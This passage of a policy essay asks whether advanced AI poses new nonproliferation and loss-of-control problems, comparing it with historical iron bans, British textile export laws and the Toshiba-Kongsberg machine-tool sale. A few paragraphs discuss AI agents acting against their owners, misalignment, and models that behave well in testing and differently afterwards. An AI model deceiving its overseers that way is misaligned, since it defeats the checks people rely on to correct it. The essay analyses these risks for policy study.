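# Is advanced AI a new kind of problem? Loss of control and nonproliferation compared with earlier technologies

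## The two arguments and what a difference in kind would be

An enabling technology is one that people value mainly for what it lets them make or do, weapons included. Iron working is an old example. A recent one is CAD/CAM software (computer-aided design and manufacturing), which engineers use to draw a part on a screen and generate instructions for the machine that cuts it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also an enabling technology. The Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture*, a study of new technologies and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, classes it as one, along with 3D printing and quantum technology.

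Nearly all such technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. Whoever has one has some reason to worry about who will get it next, and governments have responded with bans, secrecy, export licences and treaties. AI has revived this worry and started a dispute. One side holds that AI raises no problem that iron working or CAD/CAM software did not already raise. The other holds that a large enough speedup, or a technology that acts by itself, creates a new kind of problem.

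If advanced AI is an old kind of problem, the old methods should be enough, though governments may need to use them more. For a government, a difference in kind is one that calls for new methods. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (September 2025) that belief in AI's uniqueness drives much of the demand for strict and global regulation, and that the belief is false.

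### Nonproliferation and loss of control

"Controlling AI" can mean restricting who has the technology, as export controls do, or making sure that whoever has it can still control it, which is the concern about loss of control.

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states, groups or people. In AI, the capability is largely in models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (parameters) that a developer sets by training on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back. Capability can also spread without a transfer of parameters, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the usual nonproliferation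 policies: export controls on hardware or software, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight release.

Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for a technology can no longer direct, correct or stop it. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using software, websites or other tools, have made it a current concern. In the feared sequence, as the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, growing capability first gives AI systems more power, meaning more ability to change their surroundings, and that power then leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) tend to have little hope of preventing the first step and work on preventing the second through alignment, the attempt to make a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor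 would rather stop capable systems from gaining power.

Loss of control and proliferation can each occur without the other. If a thousand criminal groups had a perfectly obedient model, the result would be a proliferation disaster even though every group fully controlled its copy. Conversely, one company could have the only powerful model in the world and be unable to switch it off, a problem that complete success at nonproliferation would not have prevented. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* makes the same distinction when it treats the spread of powerful AI as a major security risk even for models well short of superintelligence.

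The remedies can also conflict. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes it easier to monitor, which helps if the fear is that a system escapes its makers' control. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it also concentrates the market, so a flaw in one model exposes everyone who depends on it. Wide release lets more people build defences, but it also lets more people make an irreversible mistake. So an answer to one problem doesn't carry over to the other, and a technology may turn out to be unprecedented in only one of the two respects.

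### The argument from continuity

Set out in steps, the argument that AI is nothing new runs roughly like this:

1. A technology worth having can nearly always help somebody make weapons, and rivals have always been able to acquire such technologies and use them that way.
2. Iron working fits this description, and so does CAD/CAM software.
3. AI is a technology of the same sort.
4. So AI adds nothing new in principle.

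The argument has no recognised author in this form, but published work supports its parts. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* grants that militaries have probably adapted civilian technology for as long as they have existed. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that leads tend to be brief: America's enemies had nuclear weapons soon after America did, and every developed country now has computers, regardless of who built them first.

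The first premise is hard to deny, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Project Ploughshares accepts the history and still finds that AI "poses unique challenges for arms control", because people can add it so easily to almost any system, civilian or military. Steps 1 and 2 also concern what rivals do with a technology and leave out the case where its holder cannot stop it. For the conclusion to cover loss of control, step 3 has to mean that AI is a tool in the same sense as a forge, and that needs a separate argument.

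Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, give the strongest version of the continuity view in print. By "normal" they mean that AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and that remaining in control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. The term doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

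Much of their case is about how long a new technology takes to have effects. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them, and they argue that benefits and harms come mostly from deployment, so the slower stages determine how soon those effects arrive. Electricity did not appear in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and a forecast of slow adoption needs newer ones, though the explanation of why adoption takes time does not depend on them.

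They say arms races are an old problem too. Garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies all skimped on safety while others bore the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear them. They expect less of a race between countries than people fear, because a country that deploys AI carelessly mostly hurts itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. But they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so the best statement of the continuity view contains little about rivals arming themselves, the question that the iron-working comparison raises most directly. They do discuss misuse, arguing that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works whether attackers use AI or the internet.

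On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how organisations behave. Nobody hands consequential decisions to a system that has not first proved reliable in smaller ones, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail early, when little is at stake. Engineers can also borrow methods from other fields, such as giving a program only the access it needs, circuit breakers that halt operations past a set limit, audits, and designs that make actions reversible. The argument is weakest on deception, because a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI itself to help with detection. They may be right, but this is a prediction about a new technology, and the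 history of earlier ones gives it little support.

ITIF bases its argument for continuity on AI's history. Its essay traces the field from Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s through the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s to the expert systems of the 1980s. It attributes the recent leap to more data, more processing power and cheaper cloud computing, rather than to a fundamental breakthrough. ITIF therefore concludes that AI's risks will be manageable in much the same way as those of past technologies, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements".

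Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for continuity, concede that regulation would be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not step in before it was too late. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they also concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The forty years that electrification took are therefore no reassurance about misuse. On misuse, the continuity view has to rely instead on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever holds the technology.

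### Two replies

People who think AI is a new kind of problem usually give one of two reasons. The first is speed. If AI lets an attacker do in an afternoon what used to take a skilled team a year, defences and laws that kept up with the team may be too slow, even though each step is familiar. The second is agency. Unlike a forge, which does nothing when the smith goes home, an AI agent can keep choosing and taking actions, possibly including some its owner would forbid.

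*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, and still less that it is merely a tool. Both replies have to refute that inference. The journalist Derek Thompson argues on somewhat different grounds. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the labour market is changing slowly, but calls AI "abnormal" because its dangerous abilities emerge without even its developers foreseeing them. This could support either reply, since an unforeseen ability gives defenders no notice, which is a matter of speed, and may also be an ability to act in ways that nobody planned.

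### Differences of degree, thresholds and radical differences

Some of the dispute arises because the two sides mean different things by "different in kind." The American philosopher Mortimer Adler drew a useful set of distinctions in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about whether human beings differ from other animals in kind or only in degree. He restated them later in *Intellect* (2020 reprint).

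Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's example is two runways, one longer than the other. Things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. The important question is why one has the property and the other doesn't.

Sometimes a difference of degree underneath explains it. Ice, water and steam differ in kind: a person can walk on the first, swim in the second and breathe in the third. Yet all three consist of the same molecules moving at different speeds. Adler calls this a "superficial" difference in kind. The word is unfortunate, since it describes only how the difference arises and not how much it matters (steam drives engines and scalds people). "Threshold difference" is a better name. In Economos's *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a critique of the book, Judith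 Economos put the definition in symbols. Simplified a little, two things *x* and *y* have some graded property *P*, and there is a critical value *N*. If

*P*(*x*) > *N* > *P*(*y*)

and this fact is enough to explain why *x* has a further property *Q* and *y* does not, then the difference in *Q* is a threshold difference.

A nuclear chain reaction shows how sharp such a threshold can be. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Suppose 1,000 nuclei split, and each splitting causes *k* more on average. If *k* is 0.99, the expected number of splittings after a thousand generations is 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.01 and nothing intervenes, the number is about 21 million. Below *k* = 1 the reaction stops on its own, and above it someone has to stop it, so a difference of 0.02 in *k* can create a different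 kind of problem.

A radical difference in kind is one that no threshold in an underlying quantity can adequately explain. Adler's example was the human intellect. He had trouble finding another, and admitted that somebody could probably find an underlying difference of degree in any example from inorganic matter or nonhuman life. Economos doubted that the category was clear, noting that the definition, taken literally, makes every object radically different from every other because each is a distinct individual. She also reported that Adler accepted an empirical test of his own example: a machine that could converse as plausibly as a person would show that his reasoning about the human intellect was wrong somewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that large language models can arguably pass that test now, which would count against Adler's one example by his own standard.

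Someone who argues from speed is claiming a threshold difference. They need to name the quantity (say, the time an attack takes compared with the time a repair takes), say roughly where the critical value lies, and show what changes when AI crosses it. Showing that AI makes things much faster is not enough, just as water can get much warmer without boiling. Someone who argues from agency is claiming a radical difference. On this view, AI has the power to act by itself, tools lack it, and no amount of improvement turns a tool into an agent.

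Stated that strongly, the agency reply is open to an objection. If ITIF is right that more data and computing produced today's AI, then AI's ability to act may itself have come from crossing a threshold, and a sceptic can say that the underlying difference is still one of degree. It isn't clear that this should worry anyone who makes the reply. A government that needs new methods needs them whether the cause is a threshold or something deeper, just as a reactor operator needs control rods whether or not the difference between *k* = 0.99 and *k* = 1.01 counts as a difference in kind. By the same reasoning, the long ancestry that ITIF traces for AI, even if every date is right, cannot settle whether AI is a new kind of problem. Gradual development can still lead to a change in kind, as water heats gradually before it boils.

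Adler also gives the continuity side some support. He recognised that some differences in kind are only apparent, because the gap is large and nobody has the intermediate cases to hand. A chatbot seems different in kind from a blacksmith's hammer, but lathes, computer-controlled machine tools and CAD/CAM software may fill the gap between them.

### Five questions for every case

Past technologies can test both replies, provided that each faces the same questions:

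1. How much harm does the technology enable, and for whom?
2. Is there a choke point?
3. Can an outsider tell civilian use from military use?
4. How fast does it spread, compared with how fast defences and rules adapt?
5. Can it act against its owner?

"For whom" matters in the first because a technology that makes a strong state slightly stronger is a different worry from one that gives a small group the power of a state. The amount of harm is also harder to estimate than it looks. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises American policy for assuming that danger grows with the computing power that goes into a frontier model. It argues that adversaries can get weaponisable capabilities from small systems built for one task, using specialised data and ordinary hardware. There is also no settled definition of an "AI weapon".

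A choke point is a scarce input through which a technology can be controlled. Enriched uranium is the standard example, and advanced chips are the usual candidate for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts nuclear technology, which depends on finite materials in particular places, with technical knowledge and trained models, which people can copy indefinitely. The scarce input can also be tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. The need for it can hold a technology back for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the obstacles that still face anyone planning a biological attack.

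The third question comes from Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of why states manage to agree limits on some weapons and not on others. Since almost all technology is dual use to some degree, they reason, dual use alone cannot explain the failures. They split it into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. Integration is how widely a technology runs through the armed forces and the civilian economy. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs intrusive inspection to catch cheats. When integration is high, inspectors see too much that has nothing to do with the treaty, and states refuse to let them in. Across 24 weapons technologies, Vaynman and Volpe found a pattern close to this:

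| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | Agreement possible, with few or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspection and can often tolerate it (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" where agreement nearly always fails (cyber weapons, drones) |

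A technology's position in this table can change. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight, and the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, unlike space rockets. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

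Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that states try to regulate behaviour instead of possession. They left manufacturing techniques and other enabling technologies out of their data, but they say that most of these would also have counted as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement has ever limited them. So on this one question AI resembles earlier technologies such as CAD/CAM software, which weakens the case that it is new and is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty.

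The fourth question compares how fast a technology spreads with how fast the remedy or the law follows, though people often quote only one of these speeds. Rapid spread can be harmless and slow spread dangerous, depending on whether the response keeps up. The rate at which ordinary firms adopt a technology also doesn't show how soon attackers could use it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between frontier models and what is publicly available at a few months at most, which is the time defenders have if attackers start at once.

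It helps to answer the fifth question strictly, because an axe head that flies off its handle or a boiler that bursts is not acting against its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor separate three ways for AI to do harm. In misuse, a person intends the harm. In an accident, the system fails to work as designed. In misalignment, the system works as designed or as commanded, but the design or command did not capture what its developer or user wanted. Misalignment is closest to the kind of harm the agency reply depends on, especially when the system carries on after its owner would have stopped it. The best evidence for the agency reply would be that no other technology can do this. If an older technology could, the problem would be less new, though not necessarily smaller.

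## Iron working and textile machinery: early bans on skills, metal and machines

The argument from continuity starts from the claim that people have always had reason to fear that a rival would adopt a useful technology and make weapons with it. Written evidence of that fear is more than two thousand years old. Rulers made early attempts at control by restricting smiths, iron, ship timber, mechanics and machines, and there is enough evidence to judge how well some of these restrictions worked.

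### A ban on smiths

In 1 Samuel 13:19-22, the Philistines, who lived on the southern coastal plain of what is now Israel, ban smiths from working among the Israelites. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *How Iron Technology Changed the Ancient World* quotes their reason: "The Hebrews might make swords or spears!" Israelite farmers have to take their ploughshares and axes to the Philistines for sharpening, and when war comes, only King Saul and his son Jonathan have a sword or spear. The ban is a form of nonproliferation that restricts a skill, and it affects farm tools as well as weapons because the same smith can make both.

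Scholars long read the passage as a record of a Philistine monopoly on iron working, a craft the Philistines had supposedly brought from the Aegean. There is little archaeological evidence for this view.

*Industry and Cult in Philistia* (2025), a survey of workshops and religious objects, found no special evidence of ironworking innovation in the region's workshops, installations or finished objects. It suggests that the biblical passage led some scholars to link the Philistines with iron. The passage mentions smiths but not iron, and in Saul's time many weapons were probably still bronze. According to the Biblical Archaeology Society, iron was so precious in the twelfth and eleventh centuries BC that the period's ivory-handled iron knives have been found only in religious settings.

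If the Philistines ever had a monopoly, it did not last. The Armstrong Institute's *Is the Transition From Bronze to Iron Evidence of the United Monarchy?* describes slag and forging debris from an iron workshop at Megiddo, well outside Philistia, in the period that began around 1000 BC. The passage is still good evidence that people worried about the spread of such skills, since whoever wrote it expected readers to understand at once why a ruler would forbid a neighbour to have smiths.

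### The Han embargo on Nanyue

The Han court in China restricted iron rather than smiths. It banned the sale of iron goods at the border markets with Nanyue, a southern kingdom centred on present-day Guangzhou that the northern general Zhao Tuo had founded after the Qin empire collapsed. The Vietnamese chronicle Đại Việt sử ký toàn thư, in the English text titled *ĐVSKTT NK 2*, dates the ban to 184 BC. Zhao Tuo complained that the empress had listened to slander.

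He then attacked Changsha, a neighbouring kingdom within the Han realm. In *Provision of iron objects in the southern borderlands of the Han Empire*, Lam, Zhang and colleagues (2020) take the attack as a possible sign that Nanyue was very short of iron. Their study of objects from Han tombs in Guangzhou helps to explain such a shortage. Most of the tools and weapons were made from cast iron, yet archaeologists have found no cast-iron foundry of the period in the region, even after intensive digging around the old capital. An inventory from the tomb of a high Nanyue official lists iron goods from a centre probably in present-day Anhui, far to the north.

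Ore is fairly plentiful in the region, so the shortage came from the demands of casting iron, which takes a blast furnace, a large workforce, a great deal of fuel and enough customers to buy the output. A bloomery, a small furnace that produces iron without melting it, needs much less of everything, and people in nearby Guangxi built bloomeries at some point between the Han period and the sixth century AD. The Han court therefore had something close to a choke point in the industry rather than in the ore.

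The embargo failed to make Nanyue submit and instead brought on a war. Diplomacy followed, and the encyclopedia article *Nanyue* dates the kingdom's second tribute to the Han to 179 BC. The Han invaded Nanyue in 112 BC, and the kingdom fell the next year. Once the southerners were subjects, the government had no reason to keep the skill from them. In the first century AD, according to a Chinese history that Lam and colleagues cite, a Han official taught people in what is now Vietnam to cast iron farm tools.

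### The medieval church

Christian Europe's bans covered a longer list of goods, and the church also tried to control expertise. According to Leclercq's *Third Lateran Council (1179)*, this assembly of the Catholic Church in Rome forbade Christians to supply the "Saracens", meaning Muslims, with arms or materials for building galleys. It also forbade them to serve as captains or pilots on Muslim galleys or pirate ships. Offenders faced excommunication, loss of their property and, if captured, slavery. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council renewed these rules and extended the penalties to Christians who sold ships to Muslim powers or helped them with machines.

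The renewal is some evidence that merchants evaded the ban, because a council has little need to repeat a rule that people obey, but it does not show how much iron or timber got through. The church had no customs service, so it relied on princes and city magistrates to confiscate the goods. In the ports, many of those magistrates governed people who lived by trade.

### What Britain forbade

Britain's bans on artisans and machines lasted more than a century and left far better records. Their purpose was mainly commercial. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, written in the 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage said the official reason was fear that foreigners would use improved British machinery to compete with British manufacturers. But some of the skills also had military uses. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* explains that rival governments wanted British ironworking methods to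 make cannon of British quality, and also wanted to learn shipbuilding and sailcloth weaving.

The historian David Jeremy counted ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973). An Act of 1718, often dated 1719, dealt with skilled workers, and an Act of 1749 made it a crime to entice a workman in any British or Irish manufacture to go abroad. Parliament banned the export of textile tools and machines in 1774 and widened the ban in 1781. It exempted some cards, the wire brushes workers used to comb fibres, because exporting them kept people in work.

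The penalties in an Irish Act of 1785 suggest that lawmakers feared losing textile workers more than losing tools. Anyone who lured a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone who exported linen, wool or silk tools faced a £200 fine and forfeited the equipment.

Customs officers, magistrates and diplomats enforced the bans, and the Board of Trade, a government committee on commerce, coordinated much of their work. Officers seized machines at the ports, the government prosecuted some offenders, and officials could question emigrants under oath about their trade. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found few documented cases of perjury, but one emigrant treated the subject lightly. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, told his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he got away by swearing falsely. He answered with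 a line from the satirist Samuel Butler, that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

Jeremy concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. For example, Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept controls on machinery until 1843, so for nineteen years a mechanic who knew how to build a spinning machine could legally go to France but might still need permission to send the machine there. The Board of Trade considered applications to export particular machines, a system similar to the export licensing that governments later applied to machine tools.

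### How the skill got out

Foreigners tried to recruit the workers. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages. According to *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023), the French state also paid for some of this recruitment. Employers in France used contracts, debts and a passport system to keep the workers there. Some nevertheless sent men back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit more artisans.

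Samuel Slater is the best-known emigrant. He spent nearly seven years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-driven machine for spinning cotton. According to Jeremy, he decided to leave after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded another mechanic, John Hague, and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. According to American Heritage, Slater sailed to New York in 1789 disguised as a farmer, having memorized the design.

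Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, already had spinning machines based on Arkwright's design. He and his partners could not get them to work, according to the New England Historical Society. Slater was able to, and in 1790 he and the partners opened a water-powered mill. According to *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom, 2025), the mill's first workers were ten children and one adult supervisor. The mill took a great deal of skill to build and get running but little to operate.

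In 1783 a spinning mule reached Philadelphia from England, despite the export ban and only four years after its invention. The mule was more advanced than the spinning jenny, combining the jenny's many spindles with the rollers of the water frame. Joseph Hague, who received it, could not put it together, even though he had built the city's first known jenny in 1774-75.

Contemporaries disagreed about how much of the skill was tacit. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers told the 1824 committee that the French could copy the improved machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that a copyist needed a full-sized machine, not just a model. The millwright William Fairbairn said that the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay, a pioneer of precision tools, underestimated the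 difficulty because he judged foreigners by his own abilities.

Jeremy divides the transfer into two stages. When a technology first arrives in a country, someone who already understands it has to come too. Once local mechanics have adopted it and adapted it to their needs, they can learn about later improvements from drawings, models and books. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in Britain in 1810-11, when New England already had spinning mills. The company he founded in 1813 wove cloth by water power. A ban on artisans emigrating therefore has the most effect early on, and much less once a few have settled abroad.

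Tacit knowledge can also be written down. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) found that in the late nineteenth century, countries and colonies shifted towards the industries that gained most from British technology only where written technical knowledge was available in the local language. In Japan, productivity grew faster in these industries only after the government had produced a large technical dictionary, which gave translators words for the machinery. A dictionary cannot replace an apprenticeship, but it reduces how much a learner has to be taught in person.

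### How much time the bans bought

Rosenbloom calls the British laws "largely ineffective" and, for cotton spinning, largely futile. He cites figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark on how long British inventions took to reach the European continent:

| Invention | First use on the Continent | Years after its introduction in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Watt steam engine | 1778 | 3 |
| Spinning jenny | 1772 | 4 |
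| Newcomen steam engine | 1721 | 9 |
| Water frame | 1779 | 10 |
| Spinning mule | 1799 | 20 |

These gaps are the longest the law could have delayed first use, and the delay it caused was probably much shorter. The jenny crossed the Channel two years before the 1774 ban on exporting textile machines. The water frame and the mule both crossed after the ban, but the mule took twice as long, so something besides the ban must explain the difference. The mule was more complicated, and war between Britain and France disrupted trade in the 1790s.

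Private secrecy may have mattered more than the law. Mill owners shut out strangers, and many enclosed their factories with high walls and a gatehouse. Artisans also resisted teaching foreigners because they knew that sharing a skill would eventually lower the wages it earned. Jeremy's later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, names secretiveness as the greatest barrier to the worldwide spread of cotton and machine-making technology. It also finds that the technology's spread between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans, as one would expect if only insiders had the necessary knowledge.

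Rosenbloom puts more weight on cost. In his account, getting the information was often easier than running the machines at a profit in a country short of capital and labour. Ten years after Slater's mill opened, American mills had about 2,000 cotton spindles, compared with 3.3 million in Britain. British cloth was cheaper in America than American cloth, even after shipping costs. The American industry began to grow quickly when the Embargo Act of 1807 cut off trade with Britain and France, and by the 1880s it had about a third as many spindles as Britain's. Much of the American delay would therefore have happened without any British ban.

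The bans probably delayed the spread of British technology by some years, because they made it riskier to recruit the few people who could start an industry abroad. They could not stop it permanently, because one successful emigrant could train others who were beyond the reach of British law.

### Iron and the five questions

Iron enabled serious harm, but mostly by groups that were already large. Each sword or spear needed someone to carry it, so better metal made an army more dangerous but did not give a handful of people the power of an army. Both early bans were responses to large groups, since the Philistines in 1 Samuel feared an armed people and the Han court was dealing with a kingdom.

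Iron was easier to control through the skills needed to work it than through its ore, because a ruler could watch a few smiths more easily than every hillside with ore. Cast iron could also be controlled through the furnaces, fuel and labour of the whole industry it required. The Azrieli Foundation's *Unearthing Ancient Metalworking Practices* notes that iron is sometimes called a "democratic metal" because its ores are so widespread, though extracting and working it takes great know-how.

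An outsider could tell a sword from a ploughshare but not a civilian smithy from a military one. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, iron was hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and arms agreements nearly always fail for technologies with both traits. Each ban on iron was imposed by one side rather than agreed between the two, and the bans hurt farmers as well as soldiers.

Iron spread over centuries. In the southern Levant, it took at least three hundred years to go from a precious material in the twelfth century BC to an everyday one by the ninth to seventh centuries. In China, smiths had cast iron by the seventh century BC, but the rival states adopted it widely only after about 500 BC. Archaeologists usually hold that the far south had no developed iron industry until the fifth or sixth century AD, roughly a thousand years after casting began, although some now argue for an earlier start.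 Rulers and armies had generations to adjust. The cotton-spinning machines took only 4 to 20 years to reach their first users on the Continent. First use is an easier milestone than everyday use, but even allowing for that, spread had become much faster long before computers.

A smithy cannot act against its owner. It can burn down or be seized by a rival, but it does not choose a target, and it stops working when people stop feeding the fire, working the bellows and striking the metal. A water frame drew its power from a river, but it still needed people to supply cotton and mend broken threads, and it halted when someone closed the sluice. Only the skilled workers could defy their masters. People in Slater's home town called him "Slater the Traitor", and Britain tried to control men like him through laws that imposed fines, oaths and prison.

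## CAD/CAM software and machine tools: submarine propellers, chip design and printed guns

Samuel Slater took the design of a spinning machine out of England in his memory. In the second half of the twentieth century, engineers transferred part of a machinist's skill to software and electronic controllers, which a company could ship or send over a network. A government that wanted to keep this skill from a rival could now restrict machines, programs and design files as well as people, and its chances of success depended heavily on which it restricted.

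### From a drawing to a part

With CAD/CAM software and a computer-controlled machine tool, a workshop makes a metal part in roughly five steps:

1. An engineer draws the part on screen as a three-dimensional model with exact dimensions.
2. Other software simulates how the part will bear loads, or how air or water will flow past it, and the engineer adjusts the shape.
3. A programmer chooses the block of metal, the cutting tools and their speeds, and the CAM software calculates a path for each tool.
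4. The software translates the paths into code for the particular machine. In G-code, the commonest format, the line "G1 X10 Y5 F200" typically moves the tool in a straight line to a point 10 millimetres along one axis and 5 along another, at 200 millimetres a minute.
5. The machine's controller reads the code and drives the motors, while an operator clamps the metal, replaces worn tools and measures the result.

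A 3D printer follows similar code but builds the part up in layers.

An axis is a direction in which the controller can move or turn the tool or the metal. A lathe needs two to shape a shaft. A propeller blade twists along its length and partly hides the blade behind it, so the cutter has to tilt as it travels, which usually takes five axes moving at once. The finish matters too, because a round-nosed cutter leaves a small ridge between one pass and the next. If the nose has radius *R* and the passes are a distance *s* apart, the height of the ridge is about

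*s*² / 8*R*

A cutting tool with a 10 mm radius, making passes 2 mm apart, leaves ridges 0.05 mm high. Halving the gap cuts the ridges to about 0.0125 mm but doubles the number of passes. On a propeller several metres across, this takes a machine a long time and a person with a grinder even longer.

None of these steps depends on what the part is for. The blades of a power-station turbine, a jet fighter's engine and a submarine's propeller all have twisted surfaces, and a machine that cuts one well can often cut another if it is the right size. An inspector could count the machines in a factory, but would have to monitor the programs they ran, year after year, to know what they made. This is why Vaynman and Volpe expected the military and civilian uses of most manufacturing techniques to be hard to tell apart.

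### The sale to Leningrad

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in January 1950. President Reagan said that its 16 members relied on a "qualitative technology edge" in their weapons (Reagan Library, 1987). *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a voluntary arrangement without a treaty, with a staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, and each policed its own exporters, which Norway did with six officials.

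One CoCom rule barred members from selling milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a company about half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine had been selling to the Soviet Union since 1975 to make up for orders lost after the oil shock. It agreed to supply propeller-milling machines, and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk agreed to supply the controllers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists two batches:

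| Contract | Machines | Price | Cover story |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high and over 220 tonnes, for propellers up to 30 feet (9 metres) across | $17.4 million | A simpler model, for a civilian electricity plant |
| April 1983 | Four five-axis machines | $10.7 million | Drilling machines |

The figure of nine comes from pairing two five-axis units that share one axis. The Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) explains how the company got such machines past the trade ministry. Toshiba Machine fitted a two-axis control device and obtained a certificate that the machine fell outside the restrictions. It had secretly designed the controls so that technicians could convert them in the Soviet Union, with Kongsberg's help. The law therefore limited a property that depended largely on the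 controller, and the controller could be changed after export.

The ministry didn't examine the application closely. The court found that its officials normally assumed exporters' forms were accurate, and that they trusted the large trading house that handled the sale. Wrubel adds that the model named on the application did not appear in Toshiba Machine's brochures, and that no inspector asked about it.

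The Soviet buyers needed a good deal of help with the machines. Over eighteen months, engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the first four, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check them and consult the company's experts. The contracts included five years of service. When the Soviet side complained about the machines' performance, Toshiba Machine sent twelve new cutter heads and revised programs in the summer of 1984. American mill owners had needed similar help in the 1780s, when nobody could get their English spinning machines to work, but the Soviet buyers had the help of the manufacturer itself.

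### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

Submarines need to be quiet to avoid detection, but their propellers can be heard at great distances. Some of the noise comes from cavitation, when the blades cause pressure changes in the water. Some is a low, regular tone that the blades make as they cut through the wake of the fins and other fittings on the hull. Wrubel cites an ocean engineer who said that one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia. The Soviet navy knew about its problem because John Walker, an American who spied for Moscow, had told it how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines.

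A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on detection to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the distance at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10. According to King's College London, other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had a sound way to calculate the cost.

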